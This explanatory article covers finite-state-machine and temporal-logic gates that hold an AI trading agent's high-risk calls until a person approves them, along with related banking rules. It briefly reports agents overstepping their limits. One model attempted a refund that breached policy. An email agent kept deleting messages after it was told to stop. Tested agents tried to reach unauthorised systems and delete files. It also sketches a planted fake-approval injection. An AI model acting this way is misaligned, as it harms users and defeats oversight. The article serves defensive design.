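# Finite-state-machine rules that make AI agents wait for human approval before high-risk actions

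## What is an approval rule, and why is it checked outside the model?

An approval rule lets an AI agent take a certain action only if certain events, including a person's approval, came before it. Such rules are needed because language models connected to other software can now send messages, delete files, pay refunds and buy shares, and some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo. A bank might let an agent read the news unsupervised but still want a person to look at every order before it goes out. The shortest form of the rule is "approve before execute", and a small program separate from the language model can check it.

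An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. The model receives the task and produces text. If the text contains a *tool call*, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, a surrounding program extracts the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces more text, and the loop continues until it writes an answer with no tool call. The model therefore only writes requests, and other software carries them out. For example, the model in a bank's agent might write `execute_order("ACME", 500)` to buy stock, but the bank buys nothing until other software acts on that text.

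Suppose the agent has three tools. `research_share` fetches news and figures about a company, `draft_order` writes an order into the bank's system without sending it, and `execute_order` sends that order. The bank has decided that `execute_order` must not run without a person's approval, which makes it a *high-risk action*. The head of the trading desk approves the order in a separate system, and from there the approval enters the *trace*, the ordered record of tool calls, approvals and other events in one run.

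*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents that came out of model risk management at Barclays, uses a very similar case. An agent does market research, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Each step may look compliant by itself, but the sequence breaks the bank's policy because it lacks the required independent approval between the analysis and the execution.

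### Three ways to require approval

The bank could simply tell the agent, in its prompt, not to execute an order before the desk head approves it. It could attach a permission to the tool, much as one sets permissions on a file. Or it could write a rule about the trace. The differences show when the same events happen in a different order:

```
Trace A:  research_share → draft_order → approval → execute_order
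Trace B:  research_share → draft_order → execute_order → approval
```

The bank wants trace A. In trace B, the desk head approves a trade after it has already gone through, perhaps in a batch at the end of the day.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a detailed permission system. An allow rule lets a tool run, an ask rule requires the user's confirmation each time, and a deny rule blocks the call. When several rules match, deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow. Some rules also check the arguments, so a user can forbid one command and permit another that goes through the same tool. But none of these rules depends on what the agent did earlier. The permission is a function *p*(*c*) of the call *c*. Both traces contain the same call, for 500 shares of ACME, so *p*(*c*) has the same value in both. No setting can therefore let trace A finish and stop trace B, because "allow" also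 lets B run and "deny" also blocks the last step of A.

"Ask" comes closest, and it may be all that one person working at their own keyboard needs, since the question appears before the call runs. But the approval has to be given at that moment by whoever is sitting there. An ask rule cannot use an approval that the desk head gave an hour ago in another system, or require the approver to be someone other than the person who started the agent. In trace A, it would prompt the wrong person to approve an order that already has approval.

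A rule over the sequence is a function *r*(*h*, *c*) of the call *c* and the history *h*, which is the trace up to that call. When the agent calls `execute_order`, *h* contains the research, the draft and the approval in trace A, but only the research and the draft in trace B. Because the inputs differ, the rule can give different verdicts.

Kamath and colleagues built a small language for writing such rules, and its central word is `before`. In one of their examples, a shop's customer service agent may look up the details of an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email. The rule also requires that the customer lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that customer. Without the ownership condition, a customer could identify herself correctly and then read a stranger's order. The share agent's rule needs a similar condition, so that approval of one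 order does not release another.

To enforce "approve before execute", a program does not have to reread the whole trace at every call. It can use a *finite-state machine*, a device with a fixed, finite set of states that moves from one to another as events arrive. A coin-operated turnstile is one: a coin takes it from locked to unlocked, and a person walking through takes it back to locked. For a single order the bank's machine also needs two states, "not approved" and "approved". It starts in "not approved". Research and drafting leave the state as it is, the desk head's approval changes it to "approved", and `execute_order` may run only in that state and returns the machine to "not approved". Trace A passes. In trace B the machine is still in "not approved" when the third event arrives, so the call does not run. (A real machine has to deal with expired approvals and altered orders too,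 which takes more states and a proper definition.)

A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace and checks whether a rule has been broken. A *gate* is a monitor placed in front of a tool, where it can run, hold or refuse each call.

| | What decides | What the decision depends on | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | Whatever is in the model's input at that moment | Probably runs | The model should wait, but may not |
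| Permission on `execute_order` | Separate code | The call alone | Runs, stops or prompts the user, depending on the setting | The same as in trace A |
| Rule over the sequence | Separate code | The call and the trace before it | Runs | Stops at `execute_order` |

### A request to the model and a check on the call

An instruction in the prompt can't block a tool call. It is text in the model's input, so it only makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. If the model writes the forbidden call anyway, nothing between that text and the tool stops it. The prompt can still look like the strongest of the three options because the model has the whole conversation in front of it, and the instruction can be in plain English and cover situations that nobody foresaw.

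Kamath and colleagues give an example from a standard test of customer service agents. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) explicitly required the shop's refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to his PayPal account. His script told him to call any refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, attempted the PayPal refund. When the researchers added their checker, the same request ended in a refusal and a handover to a human.

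An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog an account by Summer Yue, who had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Yue was Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is one user's account of one incident, but compaction is ordinary, and any long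 task can run into it.

A gate would not have had this weakness, because its rule is kept outside the conversation, where neither compaction nor an angry customer can change it. Somebody might also plant the sentence "the desk head has approved this order" in a web page that the share agent reads during its research. The sentence may well mislead the model, but it does not change the state of the machine as long as only the bank's approval system can report an approval and every order must pass through the gate to reach the exchange. Meeting both conditions takes some engineering.

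Anthropic's documentation likewise says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in the prompt affect only what the model tries to do. Developers can also add what Anthropic calls a hook, a program of their own that runs before the permission rules and can deny a call. A hook that kept a record of earlier events could enforce "approve before execute", which the built-in allow, ask and deny settings cannot.

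The instruction is still useful. Models follow such instructions more often than not, and an agent that knows about the rule will request approval at the right time instead of running into refusals. It therefore seems sensible to have both the instruction and the gate. Newer models may comply more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the bank would still learn about exceptions only when they happen. With the gate, the bank can read the code in advance and test it on every order of events it cares about.

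### Dual control and access by history

The idea is much older than AI agents. Banks routinely use *dual control*, the requirement that two different people take part in one consequential action, for money transfers. For customers, First National Bank Alaska's *What is dual control?* says that no single user may both initiate and approve a wire. *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, guidance for US bank examiners, describes a similar process inside the bank. One employee enters the payment message, and an independent employee at a second terminal checks that it is accurate and properly authorised. Only then should the bank send it to the Federal Reserve.

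The terms vary a little. FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2015), a manual chapter from the US deposit insurer, uses "dual control" for joint custody, as with a vault that needs two keys held by different people, and "segregation of duties" for splitting a transaction between people. It also describes a control close to a gate, in which bank software can place a hold on a dormant account. A teller can then open the account for a customer, but a second person has to approve any transaction. The FDIC adds that well-designed automated controls of this sort are generally considered better than manual ones.

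The computer scientist Ravi Sandhu turned the office procedure into a rule over sequences. He proposed the notation in 1988, in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, and Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, worked it out for a company that pays its bills by check:

```
prepare • clerk;   approve • supervisor;   issue • clerk
```

The semicolons mean that three different people must carry out the steps in this order. After each step, the system replaces the role with the name of the person who did it. Once Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the line reads "prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • clerk", and the system will let Harry issue the check but not Tom. Tom can still issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared, because each voucher has its own history. With paper vouchers, Sandhu notes, everything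 depended on employees being vigilant and refusing improper ones. An instruction in a model's prompt is roughly similar, because it depends on the model to follow it.

Sandhu requires two different people, so the agent does not count as one of them. If the desk head tells the agent to buy ACME and then approves the draft, the desk head has done both jobs. To enforce dual control, the rule has to compare the approver's name with the name of whoever gave the agent its task.

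Computer security researchers also turned to histories, to control programs downloaded from strangers. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, wanted to let such a program read a user's files or connect to the network, but never both, since a program that does both can leak the files. Neither action is dangerous alone, so a fixed permission for either would not work. Their policy lets the program open a file only if it has not yet opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it has not yet opened a file. They also saw that the system only has to store two yes-or-no values, recording whether the program has opened a file and whether it has opened a connection, instead of the full history. This amounts to a finite-state machine with three reachable states. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control Based on Execution History*,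 later made the rights of a piece of code depend on which other code had already run. The agent rules of Kamath and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to tool calls.

### What the rule does not judge

An approval rule checks whether a human approved the trade, not whether the trade is wise. Suppose the agent misreads an earnings report and drafts an order for 5,000 shares when 500 would have been enough, and the desk head approves it between two meetings. The gate finds the approval in the trace and lets the order through. It would also hold a sound order that lacked approval, even while the price got worse.

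Adding conditions to the rule helps only up to a point. The refund policy depended on how the customer had originally paid, which was not in the record of calls, so Kamath and colleagues had their checker look it up in the shop's data. A bank could also add a limit on the size of an order. But when the call arrives, no database records whether ACME is a good purchase for this client at this price. The second employee in the wire room reads the payment and can object to its contents, but a gate can establish only that someone had the opportunity to do so.

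An approval rule's protection also depends on who wrote it and what they left out. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that checking agents while they run is the most mature way to enforce safety rules, and that getting the rules right is the bottleneck. The research is young, and they give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty. For example, if a rule requires approval for `execute_order` but nobody listed `amend_order`, an agent could change an order from 500 shares to 5,000 without approval.

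## Which actions must wait for a person, and who decides?

A gate can hold `amend_order` only if someone has listed it as a high-risk action, which is usually the job of the organisation that runs the agent. The binding rules on automated trading in the United States and the EU require automatic limits, but they do not require a person to approve ordinary orders. Financial authorities published more specific advice on agents in 2026, but it is voluntary and largely lets each firm choose its own thresholds.

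### Sorting actions by risk

One criterion is whether the action can be undone. The share agent can delete a draft order without consequence, but once `execute_order` has bought 500 shares of ACME, the bank can only resell them at whatever the market price is then. Value matters because it limits the loss. Apart from fees, a mistaken $1,000 purchase cannot lose more than $1,000. The counterparty, or the other side of the transaction, matters more for payments than for shares bought on an exchange. A transfer to a supplier the bank has paid for years is less worrying than a transfer of the same amount to an unfamiliar account. The environment also matters, since the same call is harmless in a simulated market but serious in a live one.

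Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Depending on the tier, an agent may act on its own, may act while an operator is notified, or must wait for approval. The last column below applies the tiers to the share agent.

| Tier | Kind of action | What happens to the call | Share agent |
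|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Low risk and reversible | It runs | `research_share`, `draft_order` |
| Notify | Medium risk | It runs, and an operator knows about it | Cancelling an order that the exchange has not yet filled |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | It waits for a person's explicit approval | `execute_order`, `amend_order` |

The middle tier gives weaker protection than it may seem to, because the call goes ahead whether or not the operator reads the message. It suits mistakes that somebody can repair afterwards. The "or" in the last tier also matters. Emailing a client's account details to the wrong address costs nothing and involves no trade, but nobody can take it back, so it belongs under "approve".

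AWS advises firms to write the tiers as policies that a gateway checks before the agent can execute anything, instead of leaving them in a reference document. AWS recommends its own products for this, but the principle does not depend on them. It also warns against treating all actions alike, which either greatly slows routine work or lets a dangerous action through unchecked.

### Thresholds, and when they should change

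Assigning one tier to each tool is often too coarse, since `execute_order` can buy one share or a million. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that sets limits on several things at once, including the size of an action, the environment and the approvals it needs. Its trading example requires zero, one or two approvals, depending on the setting, and includes a threshold of $20,000 per order.

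At $50 a share, 500 shares of ACME cost $25,000 and exceed the $20,000 threshold, while 300 shares cost $15,000 and do not. If the order states the highest price the bank will pay, the gate can use that price to calculate the total. If the order accepts whatever the market offers, the gate has to estimate the price, and a careful bank would add a margin. The right threshold depends on the customer, since $20,000 would catch nearly every order at a large fund and hardly any from a small saver. A per-order threshold also fails to catch a large order that an agent splits into several small ones.

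Shajari focuses mostly on what happens when the right level changes while the agent is running. Suppose a bank has tested its agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone on the strength of those tests. Then prices start jumping, and the test results no longer apply to the market the agent is in. Shajari's system would respond by lowering the agent's position limits, requiring approval for its orders, or letting it only make recommendations, even though nobody has changed the model or the bank's policy. In tests with a simulated broker, a prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed. These tests are evidence that the code works as designed in one setting, but not that the thresholds were good, and Shajari claims no general guarantee against harm.

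The proposal also defines "stricter" exactly. One set of limits *A* is contained in another set *B*, written *A* ⪯ *B*, if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect, so *B* permits every request that *A* permits. If the bank lowers its limit for unapproved orders from $20,000 to $10,000 and changes nothing else, the new limits are contained in the old ones. If it also lets the agent trade on a second exchange, the new limits are not contained in the old ones, and so are not stricter, because the agent can now place some orders that it could not place before.

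Unlisted actions need a default. Shajari's system denies any consequential action that nobody has explicitly permitted. If someone forgets to list `amend_order`, the system blocks the call, the desk complains, and somebody adds it to the list. If the default were to allow unlisted actions, the call would run, and the bank might not notice the omission until it lost money.

### Who decides inside the firm

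The trading desk knows its orders best, but it has a reason to want a high approval threshold, since every order that waits may miss its price. It therefore makes sense for someone outside the desk to make the final decision on the threshold.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes such a division of labour in its consultation draft of June 2026. Under the draft, a firm's board of directors and senior management are responsible for setting the boundaries, which can include outright prohibitions, for example on fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. In one common arrangement, the business unit assesses the risks of its own agent, a separate risk department checks that assessment, and auditors check both. The draft also makes staff who did not design or build a system responsible for monitoring it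 while it runs.

The agent should have no part in deciding which actions must wait for a person. In Shajari's design, the software components the agent controls must not be able to rewrite the protected policy on their own. If the agent could reclassify its next order as routine, the approval rule would again depend on the model behaving well.

Someone also has to update the list as agents change. The FSB warns in its final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank can simply require that every new tool be assigned a tier before it goes live. Changing the limits from minute to minute, as Shajari proposes, is harder. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB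 recalls asking a senior banker whether an agent's limits could change with events in this way. The banker replied that the question was difficult and needed further analysis.

### What financial authorities advise

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB added these points after the consultation. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the guidance's 12 practices are voluntary, not binding international standards. Firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

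The June draft suggests requiring approval at suitable checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. For financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it suggests approval by one person or dual authorisation "above a certain value", but names no figure. It also mentions a stronger measure: denying the agent access to the payment system and having a person make the payment.

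For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the draft points to "human-in-command" oversight, where people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits. It describes "human-in-the-loop" oversight, where a person approves every decision, as suitable when accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. In "human-on-the-loop" oversight, people step in periodically or when something looks wrong. An approval rule combines these approaches because people set the limits in advance and also approve the few actions that the limits single out.

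The FSB's draft guidance suggested adapting staff controls to agents and treating them as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this from the final version and wrote instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. As Shajari points out, an employee may hold back from something they are formally allowed to do because it looks wrong, or because they could lose their job over it. A bank cannot assume that its agent will do the same, so if it lets junior traders place orders of up to $20,000, it has a reason to start the agent on a lower limit.

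On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a framework that is much closer to a gate, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers what an agent has authority to do, how a system assesses each proposed action before it runs, and which records the firm keeps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* explains that it also covers when to involve a human. The framework starts from the premise that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. Firms therefore need real-time safeguards that keep agents within mandates, policies and risk boundaries set beforehand, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper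 for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*.

The regulator MAS published SAFR after developing it with banks and financial technology companies. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A bank in Singapore can ignore it without breaking a rule. MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk management urge firms to apply controls in proportion to their risks and to how they use AI.

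### What the law on automated trading requires

Computers were sending orders to exchanges long before language models could, so regulators have already had to decide whether a person must review each order. The main US provision is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading venue, or that give customers that access. Their controls must stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders.

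The rule requires the broker to restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved in advance. Once the share agent trades through an approved account, its orders need to pass only automatic checks. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after trades, and the broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The EU's equivalent is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. It covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading, which EU law defines as trading where a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. These firms must have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency.

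RTS 6 requires a person's authorisation in three situations. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. If the firm still wants to send an order that the automatic limits have blocked, the risk department must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. This last case resembles the bank's approval rule, but it is meant for exceptional trades, and an order within the limits can go out without anyone seeing it.

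The bank's approval rule is therefore stricter than either regulation. It does not replace them, because automatic limits catch some mistakes that people make. If the desk head approves an order for 5,000,000 shares when somebody meant 5,000, a limit on order size can still stop it.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a trading agent?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

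Article 14 does not impose a general duty to approve each action beforehand. A system that acts alone might satisfy it, depending on the system's risks, if a competent person can follow what the system does and stop it. The article does contain one strict rule, a form of what banks call dual control. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

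Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

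An agent that only researches, drafts and executes share trades is not on the Annex III list. The list's financial entries cover assessing individual people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. The delay therefore makes little difference to the share-trading agent, because Article 14 would not have applied to it in August 2026 anyway. If the same bank used an agent to score loan applicants, that agent would normally count as high-risk.

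| | Status | Must a person approve an ordinary order? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding US law for brokers and dealers with market access | No, automatic limits are enough |
| RTS 6 | Binding EU law for investment firms that trade by algorithm | No, only in the three situations above |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding EU law, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | No, and it does not cover an agent that only trades |
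| FSB's final guidance | Voluntary international guidance | If the firm's own triggers require it |
| SAFR | Industry framework published by MAS | If the firm's own boundaries require it |
| AWS's tiers | A supplier's advice to its customers | If the firm classes the order as high-risk or irreversible |
| The bank's own threshold | Company policy | If the order exceeds the threshold |

Other areas of law can be stricter, and EU payment rules, for instance, tie a customer's consent to a particular amount and payee.

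### How wide should the duty be?

Because so much is left to the firm, it has to choose whether to require approval for many actions or only a few. One reason to require it for many is that a firm knows little when it first connects an agent to live systems. According to the FSB's draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong in any of them, and some errors appear only in live use. DIGIT, citing the final report, describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A limit on order value would not have caught either action, because neither has a price. A firm left to itself may also set the threshold for approval too high, because it bears the burden of waiting, while its customers may bear part of the loss when an unapproved action goes wrong.

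The case for a narrow duty is partly about cost. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer service agent. People who approve hundreds of requests may also stop reading them. Holding an order can itself do harm. If ACME is falling and the agent tries to sell, an hour's wait for the desk head may cost the client more than a slightly wrong order would have. In its draft, the FSB accepts that people cannot practically watch every decision in real time as the use of agents grows. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, responded to the draft by asking for flexibility, through principles and proportionate guidance instead of prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Both GFMA's members and Pan's employer have a commercial interest in wider use of AI, though Pan concedes that a checkpoint may be worth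 keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

A firm can sometimes avoid the choice by having people approve a standing rule instead of each action taken under it. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank whose staff approve every fraud rule that an agent proposes, so one approval can cover many payments. For the share agent, the desk head could similarly approve a plan to buy up to 2,000 ACME shares this week at no more than $50 each, and let the agent decide when to buy.

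Neither a wide nor a narrow duty addresses risks that arise between firms. Better Markets, a US advocacy group, told the FSB that practices aimed at individual institutions are necessary but not sufficient. It cited the October 2025 crash in cryptocurrency prices, when simultaneous selling by algorithms triggered about $19.3 billion in forced liquidations within an hour. If fifty desk heads each approve a reasonable sale on the same afternoon, the price may collapse even though they all followed their approval rules.

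Within one firm, the narrow duty seems right for actions known to be routine, but a firm with a new agent does not yet know which actions those are. Pan wants banks to collect evidence on where human review catches real problems, and a bank can get that evidence only for actions that somebody has reviewed. This favours requiring approval for a wide range of actions at first. The share desk could require approval for every live order in the first three months, then exempt orders under $5,000 in shares the client already holds if reviewers had read those orders carefully and changed almost none. If the agent then received a new tool or the market became much more volatile, the desk would suspend the exemption until it had fresh evidence.

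## How does a finite-state machine hold a trade until a person approves it?

Once the bank requires approval for every live order, its gate has to track each order from the agent's proposal to the trade. Two states, "not approved" and "approved", are too few. They don't distinguish an order that the desk head has rejected from one that nobody has looked at yet, so a stray approval could release either. Five states are enough to separate such cases.

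### A machine for one order

The formal name for this kind of machine is a *deterministic finite automaton*. Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, use such automata to help forecast how business processes will continue, and define one as a list of five parts, *A* = (Σ, *Q*, *q*₀, δ, *F*):

- Σ is the finite set of events that the machine can read. For an order, these are `propose`, `approve`, `reject`, `expire` and `execute`.
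- *Q* is the finite set of states. Here they are "none", "awaiting decision", "approved", "executed" and "closed", plus a state "violated" for traces that have broken the rule.
- *q*₀ is the start state, "none".
- δ: *Q* × Σ → *Q* is the transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and event.
- *F* ⊆ *Q* is the set of accepting states. A trace complies with the rule if it leaves the machine in one of them. Here that means any state except "violated".

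The agent triggers `propose` when it submits a finished draft for approval. The bank's approval system sends `approve` and `reject`. A clock triggers `expire` when an order has waited too long or an approval is too old. The agent triggers `execute` by calling `execute_order`. The table gives the next state in every case.

| State | `propose` | `approve` | `reject` | `expire` | `execute` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
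| none | awaiting decision | none | none | none | violated |
| awaiting decision | awaiting decision | approved | closed | closed | violated |
| approved | approved | approved | closed | closed | executed |
| executed | executed | executed | executed | executed | violated |
| closed | closed | closed | closed | closed | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

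The table covers several cases that "approve before execute" leaves open. The desk head can withdraw an approval until the trade goes out, because `reject` closes an approved order. An approval that arrives before the proposal has no effect, so the agent can't get approval first and fill in the order later. A closed order stays closed even if somebody approves it afterwards. If the agent changes the number of shares, the bank's system expires the old order and gives the new version its own order number and a new state machine that starts in "none".

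The choice of accepting states is also part of the rule. To check in the evening that no order was still pending, the bank could accept only "none", "executed" and "closed". This would not change the gate's decisions about individual calls, which depend only on whether a call leads to "violated". *MENTOR* (2026), which supervises agents that book travel, adds similar obligations to finish a task because its ordering rules alone would let an agent check a distance and then stop without booking anything.

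When the agent calls `execute_order` for an order in state *q*, the gate looks up δ(*q*, `execute`). If the result is "executed", the gate stores the new state and sends the order. If the result is "violated", it rejects the call and leaves the order in state *q*, so the machine behind a working gate never enters "violated". An auditor who runs the same machine over yesterday's log may well find that it ends in "violated", because the logged actions have already happened. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system that runs its machines on both proposed and recorded actions.

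### Four traces

```
Correct order
  none –propose→ awaiting decision –approve→ approved –execute→ executed

Execution without approval
  none –propose→ awaiting decision –execute→ REFUSED, stays in awaiting decision

Execution after rejection
  none –propose→ awaiting decision –reject→ closed –execute→ REFUSED, stays in closed

Second execution on one approval
  none –propose→ awaiting decision –approve→ approved –execute→ executed
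       –execute→ REFUSED, stays in executed
```

The machine holds a trade by refusing the agent's call while the order waits for approval. If the desk head approves the order ten minutes later, the same call will succeed. After a rejection or a completed trade, no later event can make the call succeed under that order number. If the agent repeats its call because it missed the exchange's confirmation, the machine refuses the repeat, and the bank ends up with 500 shares of ACME instead of 1,000.

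Mezini and colleagues write δ\*(*q*, *x*) for the state that trace *x* leads to from state *q*. The empty trace leaves *q* unchanged, and a trace that starts with event *e* and continues with *x* leads to δ\*(δ(*q*, *e*), *x*). So δ\*(none, `propose approve execute`) is "executed". The gate finds the same state by storing one state per order and updating it as events arrive.

In this design, an order counts as executed as soon as the gate sends it, before the exchange has confirmed anything. *Soteria* (2026) also gives transition rules for an agent with approvals, but under those rules, if a tool fails while running, the error goes back to the model, which tries again. Retrying is sensible for a news search, but with a trade, the connection may break after the exchange has already received the order, and a retry would then buy the shares twice. It is safer for the bank to treat the approval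 as used and have somebody find out what happened.

In *Soteria*, if a person denies approval, the system discards the call and gives the model the reason. If the agent calls another tool after its plan has finished, the system drops the call without a message. For the share agent, a message seems better in both cases, because an agent that gets none may keep trying. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the software can sometimes repair a denied call itself instead of leaving the correction to the model.

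The review process in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) uses more states, nine in all. An order starts as "suspended", moves through "pending review", "assigned" and "under review" to "approved", "rejected" or "timed out", and ends as "resumed" or "terminated". The extra states help a bank see who is holding up an order, and whether it closed because someone rejected it or because nobody answered. They would not change the four traces above.

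### The rule as a formula

Writing the table by hand is manageable for one order, but it gets error-prone as rules multiply. Researchers therefore often write a rule as a formula and let software build the machine. The usual language is *linear temporal logic over finite traces*, or LTLf, which adds operators about time to "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). It suits agents because an agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions, as Dantas and colleagues point out. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, define these operators, among others:

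| Formula | Holds at an event if |
|---|---|
| G *a* ("always") | *a* holds there and at every later event |
| F *a* ("eventually") | *a* holds there or at some later event |
| *a* U *b* ("until") | *b* holds there or later, and *a* holds at every event before that |
| *a* R *b* ("release") | *b* holds up to and including the first event where *a* holds, or to the end of the trace if *a* never holds |

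For "no execution until approval", the obvious formula is ¬execute U approve. It is slightly wrong, because "until" also requires the approval to come. If the desk head rejects the agent's only order and the agent stops for the day, the trace breaks this formula even though no trade took place. The version with "release" does not have this problem:

```
ρ  =  approve R ¬execute
```

An execution must not occur before the first approval, and if no approval ever comes, it must not occur at all.

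Mistakes like the one with "until" are a reason to be cautious when a language model translates rules from English. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated English into a language for describing planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. The figure for temporal logic could be quite different.

Even the corrected formula is weaker than the machine. It rules out execution without approval and execution after rejection, because in both traces `execute` comes without an earlier `approve`. But it allows the second execution, because the first approval fulfils ρ permanently. The agent could then buy 500 shares a hundred times, or trade after the desk head had withdrawn the approval. Every trace that the machine accepts satisfies ρ, since an order can only reach "approved" through an `approve` event. However, the machine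 would end in "violated" on many other traces that satisfy ρ.

A stricter formula constrains the events before each execution. It uses two past-time operators, which *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) defines along with time limits. "Previous", written Y, refers to the event just before. "*a* since *b*", written *a* S *b*, means that *b* held at some earlier or current event and *a* has held at every event after it, up to now.

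```
G (execute → Y ((¬execute ∧ ¬reject ∧ ¬expire) S approve))
```

The formula requires an approval before the agent executes an order, with no other execution, rejection or expiry between the two. The second execution now breaks the rule because the first one used up the approval. The formula is still slightly more lenient than the machine, since it allows a new approval to reopen a rejected order. More conditions would prevent this, but many people would then probably find the table easier to check.

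Monitoring past operators takes little computation. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that "previous" and "since" need only the state at the previous step. For "*a* since *b*", that state is a single yes-or-no value *s*, which the monitor updates at event *i* by the rule *sᵢ* = *bᵢ* ∨ (*aᵢ* ∧ *sᵢ*₋₁). The versions with time limits can also replace the `expire` event. For instance, the bank could require that an approval occurred no more than 60 minutes before the execution.

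### Compiling the formula into a machine

For every LTLf formula there is a machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. One way to build it is to work out, for each possible event, what the rest of the trace would still have to satisfy. By the definition of "release", ρ requires two things at each event: the event is not `execute`, and either it is `approve` or ρ still holds for whatever follows. This gives three cases:

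```
after propose, reject or expire:   true  ∧ (false ∨ ρ)  =  ρ
after approve:                     true  ∧ (true  ∨ ρ)  =  true
after execute:                     false ∧ (false ∨ ρ)  =  false
```

No later event can change "true" or "false", so the search ends here. The three results, ρ, "true" and "false", are the states of the compiled machine. It starts in ρ, and "false" corresponds to "violated". Both ρ and "true" are accepting, because a run that ends without an approval or a trade has not broken the rule. The machine shows the formula's weakness, since no event leads out of "true".

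*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on robot planning, uses the existing programs LTLf2DFA and MONA to turn each rule into a separate machine automatically. These programs label each transition with a condition instead of listing every combination of facts, because five facts that can be true at the same time give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An order machine that reads exactly one event at a time needs only five columns in its transition table, one for each event.

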